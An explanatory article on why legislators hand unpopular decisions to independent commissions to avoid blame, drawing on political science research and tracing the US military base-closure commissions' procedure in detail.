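# Handing unpopular decisions to independent commissions to avoid blame, and whether it would work for AI emergency measures

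## What does it mean to hand an unpopular decision to a commission?

Legislators sometimes pass a law that gives a painful decision to a commission of outsiders, hoping that voters will not blame them for the result. The best-known American example is the closing of military bases. In 1993 a federal commission decided to close the Charleston Naval Shipyard in South Carolina. The shipyard closed despite local resistance, eliminating thousands of stable government jobs (Verkouw 2024, a master's thesis). No member of Congress had to vote for the closure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a base-closure list took effect once the president had approved it, unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the whole list within a set period.

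One motive for handing an unpopular decision to a commission is what political scientists call blame avoidance, which means acting so that voters do not hold you responsible for a loss, even if you have to give up credit or control. A legislature delegates a decision when it transfers it by law to another body, such as a central bank, a regulatory agency or an independent commission. Members of an independent commission are not serving legislators and do not take instructions from them. Some independent commissions only advise, while others make binding decisions.

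A legislature may also delegate because it lacks the time or expertise, so the existence of a commission does not prove that anyone was trying to avoid blame. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) point out in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* that politicians who prepare for blame do so out of public view, and that researchers usually have to infer the motive from the resulting institutions.

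### Weaver's theory of blame avoidance

Well into the 1980s, most political scientists explained the behavior of members of Congress by the pursuit of credit. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) described legislators who claim credit for benefits to their districts. When nobody would believe such a claim, they turn to position-taking, which means speaking or voting to show constituents where they stand, whether or not it changes the outcome. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued instead that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones.

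The reason is that voters have a negativity bias, a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, connects this bias with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on loss aversion, and adds that people pay more attention to bad news than to good.

Because of this bias, a policy can lose a legislator votes even when its financial gains and losses are equal. Suppose it takes $500 from each of 10,000 constituents and gives $500 to each of 10,000 others. If one in five losers votes against the legislator because of it, and only one in ten winners votes in favor, the legislator loses 2,000 votes and gains 1,000. If another body could make the same decision, and both groups then neither blamed nor credited the legislator, the legislator would forgo the 1,000 votes but avoid losing the 2,000. This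 is why Weaver predicts that politicians will give up discretion even when keeping it would let them claim some credit.

Weaver thought the incentive to avoid blame varied, and was strongest where a policy brings high net costs to one part of a legislator's constituency and high net benefits to another. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, went further and argued that neither avoiding blame nor claiming credit always dominates. The choice depends on how well politicians can keep the losers from noticing their losses. Specialists knew the dangers of asbestos by the mid-1930s, yet the US government mainly promoted the industry well into the 1970s. While the harm stayed obscure, members of Congress could claim credit with the industry at little risk. In Twight's model, they switch to avoiding blame when they can no longer deceive the general public about the damage. The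 disagreement matters less for a base closure than for asbestos, because politicians cannot hide a closed shipyard from the people who worked there.

Weaver also listed the ways in which politicians go about avoiding blame. Hinterleitner and Sager's analysis of blame makes the list easier to follow. Blame has two ingredients, they explain: people must perceive a loss, and they must hold somebody responsible for it. Some of Weaver's strategies work on the first ingredient. A politician can limit the agenda, so that the painful choice never comes up, or redefine the issue so that fewer people see themselves as losers. Others work on the second:

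- passing the buck, which means letting another body make the decision;
- finding a scapegoat, which means pointing to someone else as the culprit;
- circling the wagons, which means deciding jointly with as many other politicians as possible, so that no single one stands out;
- jumping on the bandwagon, which means deserting an unpopular position for the popular one.

Handing an unpopular decision to a commission is a form of passing the buck. It changes who makes the choice, but the decision still causes a loss that everyone can see.

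A politician can look for a scapegoat after the damage is done, but Hinterleitner and Sager argue that delegation usually has to come first, because an arrangement made in the middle of a scandal lacks credibility. They give the example of officials who must decide on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals and who rely on expert commissions to back them up. If a released prisoner commits another crime, the officials already have someone to share the responsibility. But a politician needs the formal authority to delegate a decision, and the bodies due to receive it may object. Politicians who delegate also give up the credit if things turn out well.

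### Arnold's conditions for traceability

Weaver's theory explains why a legislator would want distance from a loss. It leaves open how much distance is enough, and here the usual starting point is R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Arnold wanted to know how Congress ever manages to pass laws that serve the general public while hurting groups who will notice. Part of the answer is traceability: how easily a voter can follow a felt loss back to a government action and then to one legislator's part in it. A loss is traceable when it meets three conditions:

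1. There is a perceptible effect.
2. There is an identifiable government action that produced the effect.
3. There is a visible contribution by the legislator to that action, such as a recorded vote.

A new federal tax of 10 cents on a gallon of gasoline meets all three conditions if the driver's representative voted for it. Drivers see the higher price whenever they fill the tank, news reports tell them that the tax is the cause, and an opponent can print the representative's vote on a leaflet. If the price rises by 10 cents because crude oil has become more expensive, drivers pay just as much, but the second condition fails because no government action caused the increase. If the tax rises by 10 cents under a formula that an earlier Congress wrote into law, drivers again pay the same amount and know that government caused it, but the third condition fails because their present representative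 never voted for the increase.

Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists four things that affect whether people notice a policy's effect: its size, how soon it follows the policy, how close together the affected people live, and whether somebody articulate is on hand to complain. Size is relative. A proposed gasoline tax of 10 cents looks modest, but it drew furious opposition because drivers compared it with the price they were used to. Costs that fall heavily on a few places or groups attract those groups' attention. Broad costs, spread over most of the population, may be less perceptible, according to another set of reading notes, *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010). But broad costs can still provoke opposition, as the gasoline tax did even though nearly every household would have paid it.

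Legislators can also deliberately make it harder to trace an unpopular decision to their votes. Arnold describes leaders who hide a pay raise in an unrelated bill, or who combine many unpopular items in one huge bill so that voting for it need not look like voting for any single item. Handing the decision to a commission is another of these procedural devices.

Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, compared two employment programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidized jobs in private firms. The direct government jobs affected how people voted, and the subsidized jobs did not. This is good evidence for the theory's second condition, that people must recognize government as the source. But the study concerns a benefit, not an unpopular decision, and it does not separately test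 whether voters connect a policy to an individual legislator, which is the link a commission is meant to cut.

*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites took traceability into account when they weighed policies, but prospective voters were indifferent to it. The voters' indifference is limited evidence against Arnold, because his chain starts from an effect that a voter has already felt, and people choosing among hypothetical policies have felt nothing yet. The experiments do suggest that politicians believe traceability matters, which is enough to explain why they design laws around it, whether or not the designs work.

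### Three kinds of commission

Commissions differ in what has to happen before their proposals hurt anyone, and the difference decides whether they can break Arnold's third link.

The most common kind of commission only advises. The Congressional Research Service counted 174 congressional commissions created between 1989 and 2025. These are temporary bodies that Congress sets up, helps to appoint and receives reports from, and their recommendations are normally advisory. The count includes both commissions that plan anniversaries and commissions that study policy, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence of 2018. Not all 174 are independent, because some include serving members of Congress.

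Presidents also appoint advisory commissions. One under Ronald Reagan produced the recommendations behind the 1983 law that stabilized the finances of Social Security, the federal pension program, for several decades. Weaver considers the commission a success but notes that it very nearly failed, and that Social Security was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. That deadline may have contributed as much to the outcome as the commission did. Congress still had to pass the law, with its members' votes on record.

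A second kind of commission writes a proposal that takes effect only if the legislature votes for it. Congress occasionally puts such proposals on a "fast track", with special rules that speed a bill to a decision. A proposal can also fail before it reaches Congress. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the federal deficit needed a supermajority of its own members to formally submit its recommendations, and it never got one. If it had, members of Congress would still have had to vote for higher taxes or lower benefits.

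The third kind makes decisions under a disapproval rule, which means they take effect unless the legislature votes to stop them. The base-closure commissions of 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005 worked this way, and they are the only ones that the Congressional Research Service describes as having this power. The Service does not sort its 174 commissions by legal force, so there is no exact count of each kind, but binding commissions are plainly the exception. Congress had to accept or reject each base-closure list whole, without amendment.

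Only a disapproval rule lets a loss take effect without legislators voting for it, because the loss goes ahead if Congress does nothing. If a commission is advisory, or its proposal needs approval, the loss happens only if a majority votes for it, and each of those votes is the visible contribution that Arnold's third condition requires. Under a disapproval rule, a member whose district is about to lose a base can speak and vote against the list and still be outvoted. The base closes, but an opponent searching the record finds only a vote to save it. This is what Mayhew calls position-taking, and the rule makes it easy.

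The protection is incomplete. Members voted for the law that set up the commission, but they did so before anyone had chosen the bases, so an angry voter has to trace the closure back to the commission, and the commission back to a vote on procedure. If a resolution of disapproval reaches the floor, a member who votes against it is also, in effect, voting to let the list stand. That carries little risk for a member with no base on the list. The rule also doesn't affect Arnold's first two conditions. The shipyard workers in Charleston knew that they had lost their jobs and that the federal government was the cause, so the rule could protect their own representative much more than it could protect the government as a whole.

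The arguments for and against commissions go beyond blame. In their favor, the Congressional Research Service lists expertise, the ability to take up subjects that fall under several congressional committees, the credibility of a bipartisan membership, and the publicity that well-known commissioners attract. It also describes a collective action problem. Nearly all members of Congress may agree that the country has too many military bases, but each fights for the one at home, so none closes. A commission lets members bind themselves jointly and protects each from the charge of failing to "save" the local base.

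Critics reply that Congress is abdicating its responsibility, that appointed commissioners don't answer to voters and may meet in private, and that commissions can cost over $10 million for reports that Congress then ignores. The complaint about ignored reports applies to commissions that only advise. Congress hasn't really given its decision away to such a commission, because it can reject the advice. Legislators can still use the commission to put off taking a side, but Congress must eventually vote if the policy is to take effect. The charge of abdication is more serious when a commission's decisions stand unless Congress stops them.

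Some critics add that legislators take credit for a commission's work if it proves popular and disown it if it doesn't. This is in tension with Hinterleitner and Sager's view that politicians lose credit when they delegate. Voters who cannot trace a loss to their representative should also have trouble tracing a gain, unless the representative can publicize gains and keep quiet about losses.

Legislators rarely use a disapproval rule, even though it seems to protect them much better than the alternatives. Weaver finds that policymaking commissions fail far more often than they succeed, and attributes much of this to partisan division over goals. Commissions do best when the parties are not far apart on substance and mainly need protection from blame for an unpopular cut. On taxes and benefit programs such as Social Security, members of Congress have refused to give commissions strong procedural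 protection because they fear a change they would dislike and could not block.

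## Why would a legislator gain from giving the decision away?

A legislator who hands over an unpopular decision loses control of the outcome, and perhaps also the credit if things go well. Political scientists and economists have built several models of when that price is worth paying. A simple formula helps to keep track of what each model adds. It is only an illustration and comes from none of them:

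expected vote loss = share of constituents hurt × penalty per hurt voter × share of blame traced to the member

The penalty is the chance that a voter hurt by the decision will stop supporting a member they hold wholly responsible. The share of blame runs from 0, if nobody connects the loss with the member, to 1, if everybody does.

Suppose a decision hurts 20 percent of constituents and the penalty is 0.3. If the member votes for it on the record, 90 percent of the blame might reach the member, who then loses 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, or 5.4 votes in every 100. If a commission makes the same decision and only 30 percent of the blame reaches the member, the loss falls to 1.8 votes in every 100. These numbers are invented, but the whole gain comes from reducing the share of blame that reaches the member.

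*Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways that delegation can reduce the blame a legislator receives. Voters may instead blame the body that made the decision, or they may find responsibility so hard to sort out that they blame nobody in particular.

### Trading credit for blame

The political scientist Morris Fiorina asked why Congress so often regulates an industry by setting up an agency instead of writing the rules into law and leaving the courts to enforce them. His *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982) surveyed the possible explanations. Legislators might believe that agencies are better at regulating, hold an ideology that favors administrators, or be unsure how regulation will work out. They might also want to avoid the political and other burdens of regulating directly. A companion paper, *Group Concentration and the Delegation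 of Legislative Authority* (1982), focused on the political incentives and set aside the managerial ones. Fiorina returned to legislators' uncertainty in *Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power* (1986).

Regulation costs somebody money, and if Congress writes the rule, the people who pay can look up who voted for it. The political argument is that members can disguise their part by having an agency write the rule instead. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) summarizes the resulting claim that legislators take credit for "solving" a problem and avoid blame for the pain that the solution causes.

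*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson's version of the argument, in which delegation moves both credit and blame to the agency. Congress then prefers to delegate if this moves mostly blame, and to write the law itself if it moves mostly credit.

The invented example can also include credit. Suppose the same decision helps 40 percent of constituents, and one in ten of them would reward a member they held wholly responsible. If the member votes on the record and receives 0.9 of the credit, the member gains 3.6 votes in every 100 and loses 5.4, for a net loss of 1.8. If a commission decides, and the shares of credit and blame both drop to 0.3, the member gains 1.2 and loses 1.8, for a net loss of 0.6.

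Delegation can therefore benefit a member even when it hides credit and blame equally well. It shrinks the number of votes the member gains or loses from the decision, which helps if the member would have lost votes. If the decision had helped 80 percent of constituents, an open vote would have gained the member 1.8 votes in every 100, and delegation only 0.6. Legislators therefore have a reason to keep popular decisions for themselves.

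### Which decisions politicians keep

In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (2005) ask which tasks a politician would give away if he or she cared only about winning elections and enjoying office. They assume that independent officials, such as central bankers, instead want to look competent, for the sake of their careers or their place in history. In their model, the result of a task depends on the ability and effort of whoever performs it. Voters see only the result, and they re-elect the politician if it is at least as good as they would expect from an average challenger.

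Voters in this model know exactly who does what, and they hold politicians responsible only for the tasks politicians keep. If voters are indifferent to risk, giving difficult tasks away wins no votes, because the chance of re-election is one half whatever the politician delegates. Voters who disliked the choice would gain nothing by replacing the politician, because the challenger would make the same choice. The politician therefore decides without regard to what voters would prefer, giving away tasks that take more effort than they are worth and keeping those that bring private rewards, which economists call rents.

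Politicians in the model never hand over purely redistributive decisions. If a politician has a cake to divide among three voters and needs only two votes, he or she gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two expect to keep their halves if the politician wins. They don't know whom a challenger would favor, so they expect an average of one third each from a challenger. They will therefore re-elect the politician even after rather poor work. Alesina and Tabellini think this is why elected politicians keep control of taxes and spending but leave interest rates to central banks.

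Delegation begins to win votes when voters dislike risk. Such voters prefer an incumbent they know to a challenger they don't, even if the incumbent is slightly below average. Suppose, in another invented example, that a voter's satisfaction is the square root of what the government delivers. The incumbent will deliver 101, while a challenger is equally likely to deliver 64 or 144, an average of 104. The voter's expected satisfaction is 10 with the challenger (the average of 8 and 12) and just over 10 with the incumbent, so the incumbent wins despite delivering less than the challenger would on average.

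The incumbent gets the full benefit of this advantage only if voters know how able he or she is. Voters can work out a politician's ability from the result of a task that involves no luck, but when luck plays a part they remain unsure, and the advantage shrinks. A politician who keeps the safe task and delegates the risky one is therefore more likely to win re-election. But voters can also judge that politician's work more accurately, so he or she has to put in more effort or take fewer rents. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how much the politician values votes relative to rents and less effort.

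Alesina and Tabellini compare the official who takes on the risky task to a scapegoat. In their model, the politician delegates to avoid the risk of bad luck, whereas a base closure is a certain loss for known people. In that respect, a closure is more like dividing resources among groups, which their politicians refuse to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini add, outside the formal model, that a scapegoat can be useful to everyone by taking the blame for unpopular but necessary policies. National politicians in Europe complain publicly that the European Commission constrains them, but some privately welcome this and even suggest how the Commission should word its recommendations.

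The model also assumes that voters don't blame politicians for any task they have delegated, so the share of blame in the formula falls to zero. A legislator worried about blame would most want to know whether that is true. Alesina and Tabellini accept that blame-shifting must have a limit. If politicians could always take the praise and pass on the criticism, they would delegate everything, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to be a bureaucrat.

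### Why voters might forgive the handover itself

Under some conditions, delegating a decision gives a legislator plausible deniability that deciding directly would not, according to a model in *Delegation and accountability* (Fox and Jordan, 2011). The legislator in the model either sets the policy or passes it to an expert bureaucrat, and considers both the policy and how the choice will look at the next election. Voters in the model draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Delegation might not protect a legislator from such voters, because if they infer that only a guilty politician would hand the decision over, they can punish the legislator without knowing what the commission did.

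According to de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, a legislator can gain from delegating a decision because voters cannot tell why the legislator did it. The reason may be good, such as the bureaucrat's expertise, or bad, such as corruption. As long as good reasons are common, a politician with a bad one can go unnoticed.

Delegating a decision protects a legislator from blame only if conscientious legislators often have good reasons to delegate it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 legislators are conscientious and 30 are captured by an industry, and that voters expect the same mix among challengers. On a highly technical question, all 100 delegate. A voter who sees a legislator delegate learns nothing, still puts the chance that the legislator is conscientious at 70 percent, and has no reason to prefer a challenger. On a simple question, all 30 captured legislators delegate but only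 10 of the conscientious ones do. Only 10 of the 40 who delegate, or 25 percent, are then conscientious, so a voter should prefer a challenger, whose chance of being conscientious is still 70 percent.

Fox and Jordan conclude that voters can sometimes be better off if the law restricts delegation, since a legislator who has to decide openly can't hide a bad motive. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) shows how unelected officials could help voters instead. In its model, honest politicians may pander by avoiding a policy they know to be right, such as a corporate tax cut, because voters would take it as a sign of corruption. Voters see only the final policy, and officials can override the politician with some fixed probability. Honest politicians stop pandering if that probability is high enough, but dishonest officials do too much damage if it is too high, so voters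 can do best with an intermediate probability.

Fox and Jordan worry about a politician who uses delegation to hide, while Lodato and colleagues worry about one who does the popular thing against his or her better judgment. Lodato and colleagues' model takes the officials' power as given, so it helps to judge whether voters gain from strong officials but cannot explain why a legislator would create them.

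### Rival explanations

A legislator may have respectable reasons to delegate, and these often apply to the same decisions that blame avoidance would explain. To tell the two motives apart, one has to look for cases where they would lead legislators to act differently.

The most familiar reason to delegate is expertise. Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Members lack the time and knowledge to write detailed laws, but an agency that does it for them may pursue its own goals. They therefore expect Congress to delegate more on complex subjects, and more when the president belongs to the party that controls Congress, because the agency is then more likely to do what the majority wants. Blame avoidance gives no reason to expect either pattern. A legislator who only wants to avoid blame can delegate to someone who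 knows no more than Congress does.

Their own example shows how hard it is to separate the motives. Airline safety is technical, and Congress leaves much of it to an agency. But politicians get little credit for a year without crashes and face intense scrutiny after a disaster, so they would have reason to delegate even if they understood aircraft perfectly. Tax law is also complicated, yet Congress writes it in great detail, because members can use it to give valuable breaks to well-organized groups. The tax code is good evidence for the law professor David Schoenbrod's argument that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws in other fields too if it wanted to.

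Legislators may also delegate to make a promise believable. The standard case is an independent central bank. A government would like businesses and unions to expect low inflation, but once they have fixed wages on that expectation, it is tempted to let prices rise. If it gives control of interest rates to a bank that it cannot easily instruct, people have more reason to believe the promise. This explanation, which economists call credible commitment, predicts delegation wherever a government would later be tempted to break its promise, even if the decision is painless or popular when the government makes it.

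A related theory holds that a majority delegates to protect its policies from whoever wins the next election. *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with American state legislators, starts from earlier research predicting that legislatures will prefer independent agencies more strongly as elections become less certain. Unlike blame avoidance, this theory concerns the policies legislators are proudest of rather than those they don't want their names on. Alesina and Tabellini object to all commitment theories on the grounds that governments have at least as much trouble keeping promises about budgets as about inflation, but almost never hand budgets to independent bodies.

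The remaining rival explanation is a collective dilemma, in which surplus military bases stay open because each member fights for the one at home. Imagine 100 districts, each with a base the country doesn't need. Each base costs taxpayers $100 million a year, shared equally, so each district pays $1 million toward it. The base brings its own district $60 million in wages and business. If only that base closes, the district loses $60 million and saves $1 million, so its member fights the closure. Two members can agree to vote for both bases, a trade known as logrolling, because each keeps a local base worth $60 million and pays $1 million for the other one. But if every member does this, each district pays $100 million a year to keep a benefit worth $60 million. All 100 districts would be $40 million better off if every base closed.

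A commission can break the deadlock by presenting all the closures as one package. This would work even if voters could trace every decision perfectly to their legislators, because each member could honestly tell constituents that the district had gained on balance. Using a commission to avoid blame, by contrast, works only if voters trace decisions poorly, but the policy doesn't have to leave anyone better off and could even make the whole country poorer.

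Epstein and O'Halloran believe that Congress delegates where its own procedures produce the most waste, such as in local spending projects, base closings and trade. Their most striking example of logrolling is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, for which the industries largely supplied the numbers. Four years later, Congress passed a law that allowed the president to amend the tariffs it had set. Alesina and Tabellini, however, cite trade as a policy that politicians keep, because competing industries make campaign contributions to influence it. The two theories can both fit trade only because they start from opposite descriptions of who controls it. Statistics on many laws are more useful here than examples.

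### A test on American laws

Lavertu (2015), in *For fear of popular politics?*, found that Congress usually delegates less on the subjects that the public follows most. If legislators delegate to avoid blame, we might expect the opposite. Lavertu tested that explanation against the view that legislators care mainly about getting the policies they want.

An earlier draft, Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (2013), describes the method, which covers 247 significant federal laws from 1947 to 1992. Epstein and O'Halloran had already calculated the share of each law's provisions that let the executive branch make policy, for example by granting waivers or setting its own criteria for awarding money. Lavertu assigned the laws to 19 subjects and measured public attention to each with Gallup polls that asked people to name the most important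 problem facing the nation.

In a typical year, hardly anyone named subjects such as agriculture or transportation. An average of 36 percent of provisions delegated power in the 98 laws on these low-attention subjects, compared with 25 percent in the other 149 laws. The gap widened slightly, to just over 12 percentage points, after Lavertu accounted for divided government and the closeness of the vote in the House of Representatives. Neither factor had a clear effect of its own.

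In the published abstract, Lavertu reports 48 percent fewer delegating provisions on high-attention subjects. The figure in the draft is 48 percent more on low-attention subjects, which means about 32 percent fewer on high-attention ones. Unless the published article uses a different calculation, 32 percent is the safer figure to use.

The gap is weak evidence about motives because it comes almost entirely from differences between subjects. Laws on the same subject did not clearly delegate less in years when the public cared more about it, so some other lasting difference between the subjects could explain the gap. Laws on the economy as a whole delegated least, at 7 percent of provisions, followed by social welfare laws at 12 percent. The public cares about both subjects, but laws on both also redistribute a lot of money, so Alesina and Tabellini's theory would also predict little delegation.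 The trade figures fit Epstein and O'Halloran's account better, since the eight foreign trade laws delegated 54 percent of their provisions, more than the laws on any other subject.

Lavertu also found some support for blame avoidance. In the published version, Lavertu concludes that fear of future public attention can lead legislators to delegate if they are divided enough, though usually they aren't. The evidence in the draft, however, concerns earlier attention. Among laws on the same high-attention subject, Congress delegated more if the public had been paying attention in the three years before the law and the House vote was close. There was no such pattern for attention in the years afterward. In both versions, blame avoidance seems to apply to the most divisive laws and not to legislation in general.

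The study has two further weaknesses as evidence about commissions. It counts powers given to the executive branch as a whole, most of which go to ordinary agencies rather than independent commissions. And the Gallup question measures how much the nation cares about a subject, which is a poor guide to who expects to lose. A base closure, for example, may get little national attention but dominate the news in one district.

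### What local officials expect to gain

In *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, Dynes and Fox asked politicians directly about the choice to give a decision away. In July and August 2014, they emailed a survey to 29,136 elected officials in American towns and cities, and 5,370 of them, or 18 percent, answered at least part of it. They studied what they call no-win situations, in which a politician has to decide a prominent issue that divides two equally important groups of supporters.

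The officials read about a fictional city councilor, Mr. Jones, three months away from an election. His council had to decide whether a developer could turn a green space into shops. Some officials, chosen at random, read that Jones's constituents were split 51 to 49 between protecting green space and development, so either decision would go against about half of them. Others read that the split was 80 to 20, one way or the other. Jones could vote to have the council decide before the election, or he could avoid a direct vote. For half of the officials, avoiding it meant passing the decision to the zoning commission, which was equally likely to approve or reject the shops. For the rest, it meant delaying the decision until after the election. Dynes and Fox asked either which choice would most help Jones's re-election or which one he would probably make. They did not ask the officials what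 they would do themselves, since few people would admit to avoiding a vote.

When the constituents were evenly split, 66.2 percent of officials chose to delegate or delay, compared with 58.7 percent when one side clearly outnumbered the other. With about 2,000 officials in each group, the difference of 7.5 percentage points is modest but far too large to be chance. Most officials favored avoiding the vote even when Jones could have pleased four-fifths of his constituents. Delegation was also more popular than delay. When the constituents were evenly split, 70.5 percent of officials offered the zoning commission chose it, while 61.8 percent of those offered a delay did.

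Dynes and Fox then asked officials to rate how a voter who favored green space would react to learning what Jones had done, from −10 (much less likely to support him) to +10 (much more likely).

| What Jones did | Green space saved | Green space lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the outcome himself | +4.9 | −5.0 |
| Left it to the zoning commission | +0.8 | −2.5 |

The officials thought that delegation would halve the blame, in line with the theory, but also that it would remove most of the credit, the opposite of what Dynes and Fox had predicted. If voters on the other side react in the same way, Jones comes out almost even from an open vote in an evenly divided town, gaining 4.9 on one side and losing 5.0 on the other. If he delegates, he gains 0.8 and loses 2.5. On the officials' own estimates, delegation should have looked worse than an open vote, yet most of them recommended it.

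One explanation is that they saw other advantages in delegating. In a smaller group of about 240 officials who read that Jones had delegated, 76 percent agreed that he did it to avoid taking a stand, but about two-thirds also agreed that he did it because the commission had experience with such matters. Many officials evidently accepted both motives. Another possibility is that the question left out the main benefit, because it concerned a voter who had already found out what Jones did. Dynes and Fox suggest that losers may be more likely than winners to look for the person responsible. If so, a politician has more to gain from being hard to trace than these scores reflect.

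The officials' accounts of their own councils suggest the behavior is common. Of roughly 450 who answered questions about their experience, 80 percent said they had faced a no-win situation in the past year, and 49 percent said they had seen colleagues try to hand such a decision to another person or body to avoid blame. The second figure could be too high, because people may be quicker to see this motive in colleagues than in themselves.

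The experiment is better evidence about motives than Lavertu's statistics, because Dynes and Fox changed only the balance of opinion, not the technical difficulty of the decision. The theory that legislators delegate to get expertise doesn't explain why they would delegate more when voters are evenly split. But the officials were advising an imaginary councilor at no risk to themselves, and more than four-fifths of those invited never answered. When Dynes and Fox asked only what Jones would probably do, and offered only the zoning commission, the even split raised delegation by 3.8 points, which could be chance. Zoning commissions also already decide questions like this one in many towns, so choosing one is a much smaller step than creating a new commission with binding power.

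## How did the base-closure commissions protect members of Congress?

Until the 1970s, the secretary of defense decided which military bases to close, and closed hundreds before and after the Vietnam War. *An Exposé on Base Realignment and Closure Commissions* (Schwalbe) reports that many members of Congress suspected the Defense Department of using closures to punish them. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer gives an example in *The Limits of Delegation* (1999). When Congress asked for defense cuts in 1986, Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, all in the districts of leading Democrats, including the Speaker of the House.

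### The deadlock of 1977 to 1988

Congress took control of base closures with a 1977 law. The Defense Department had to request each closure with its annual budget and supply studies of the financial, economic, environmental and military consequences. Members later banned some studies of possible closures and added clauses to spending bills that denied money for closing particular bases. The department closed no major bases between 1977 and 1988.

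Some of the bases that stayed open had no obvious military purpose. The Army built Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes and to watch the recently settled Mormons. By the 1980s the fort had shrunk to 1 percent of its original size, and much of what remained stood in the middle of a university campus. Utah's members of Congress still defeated the Carter administration's attempt to close it.

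The deadlock was an example of the collective dilemma described in the previous section. By the late 1980s, budget deficits were growing and most members agreed that some bases had to close, as long as they were not in their own districts. But they would not return the choice to a secretary of defense they distrusted. In 1987, Representative Richard Armey proposed letting a bipartisan commission, independent of both Congress and the Defense Department, choose the bases, and Congress adopted the idea the following year.

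The first commission had 12 members, all appointed by the secretary of defense, and did much of its work in secret. A New Jersey congressman complained that nobody from the commission had visited Fort Dix, a base in his state that it wanted to close. In 1990 a new secretary of defense, Richard Cheney, tried to go back to the old method and published his own list of bases to close. Democrats calculated that 98 percent of the job losses would fall in Democratic districts. Congress rejected Cheney's list and passed a second law, which set up new commissions for 1991, 1993 and 1995.

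### The procedure, step by step

Under the 1990 law, a closure had to pass through four stages, each of which affected how easily voters could trace the closure to their own representative.

The secretary of defense first proposed a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually meant moving some of their work elsewhere. The list had to follow the department's plan for the size of the armed forces and eight published criteria, such as military value and the effect on the local economy. Voters could therefore trace the proposed closures to the Pentagon, and a member of Congress could denounce them without having had any part in choosing the bases.

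An independent commission then reviewed the list. The president nominated its eight members after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress, and the Senate confirmed them. The commission held public hearings, made site visits, and could add or remove bases. The commissioners would never have to face the bases' workers in an election. In 1991 they voted 76 times on the commission's choices, and 57 of the votes were unanimous.

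The review also gave members of Congress a chance to oppose closures publicly. Many testified, usually against a particular closure, and occasionally the commission changed its mind. In 1991 it kept open four bases that Cheney had wanted to close, including Fort McClellan in Alabama. Members could claim credit if their base was spared and blame the commission if it wasn't. This may explain how they could keep some of the credit they are supposed to lose by delegating.

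In the third stage, the president had to accept or reject the entire list. He could send it back to the commission once with his objections, but if he rejected the revised version, that year's round was over. No president ever rejected a list. This was the only stage at which a closure needed an elected politician's active approval, so it was where voters could most easily find someone to blame.

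In the last step, Congress could stop the secretary from carrying out the closures by enacting a resolution of disapproval. The law, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, gave Congress 45 days to do so, not counting long recesses, or until it adjourned for the session if that came sooner. If Congress did nothing, the closures went ahead.

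Congress could not amend the commission's list, so no member had to vote on any base individually. The 1993 list contained 130 closures and 45 realignments. Someone who lost a job at the Charleston Naval Shipyard could find out which senators had voted to let all 175 changes stand, but there was no separate vote on Charleston.

Members of Congress could not get around the procedure by going to court. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, whose state was about to lose the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, argued before the Supreme Court that judges could review closure decisions. The court unanimously disagreed in 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, four of the justices added that Congress had deliberately kept itself from altering the package of closures and did not intend the courts to alter it either.

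### How members could protest without stopping a closure

Congress made a closure list very hard to overturn, but it gave members an easy way to bring the question to a floor vote, which most bills are not guaranteed. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) sets out the rules. Any member could introduce a resolution of disapproval within ten days of Congress receiving the list. The armed services committee could not block the resolution, because it left the committee automatically after 20 days. Any member could then ask the chamber to take it up, with at most two hours of debate and no amendments.

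These rules suited members who needed to show their constituents that they had fought the closures. On September 8, 1995, the House debated whether to reject that year's list, which included two large Air Force bases, McClellan in Sacramento and Kelly in San Antonio. Vic Fazio, who represented part of the Sacramento area, admitted that his speech was probably a "primal scream" and a "fruitless protest", according to the Congressional Record (1995). Mayer attributes these words to Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, who sponsored the resolution, but the Record and the Los Angeles Times report *County Bases Officially Spared With House’s Approval of Closure List* (1995) both attribute them to Fazio. Tejeda compared the debate to the last inning of a baseball game in which his side was far behind.

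Both speeches were position-taking, since the two men knew they would lose and said so in public. Fazio remarked that members who had "dodged the BRAC [base realignment and closure] bullet" were praising the commission, while those who had not were attacking it. The Los Angeles Times reported the same pattern in Ventura County, where both naval bases had survived and two congressmen did not join their California colleagues' complaints.

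Even a majority in both chambers might not have been enough to save a base. A resolution of disapproval needed the signature of the president, who had just approved the list it would cancel. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers a veto likely. Congress would then have needed two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override it.

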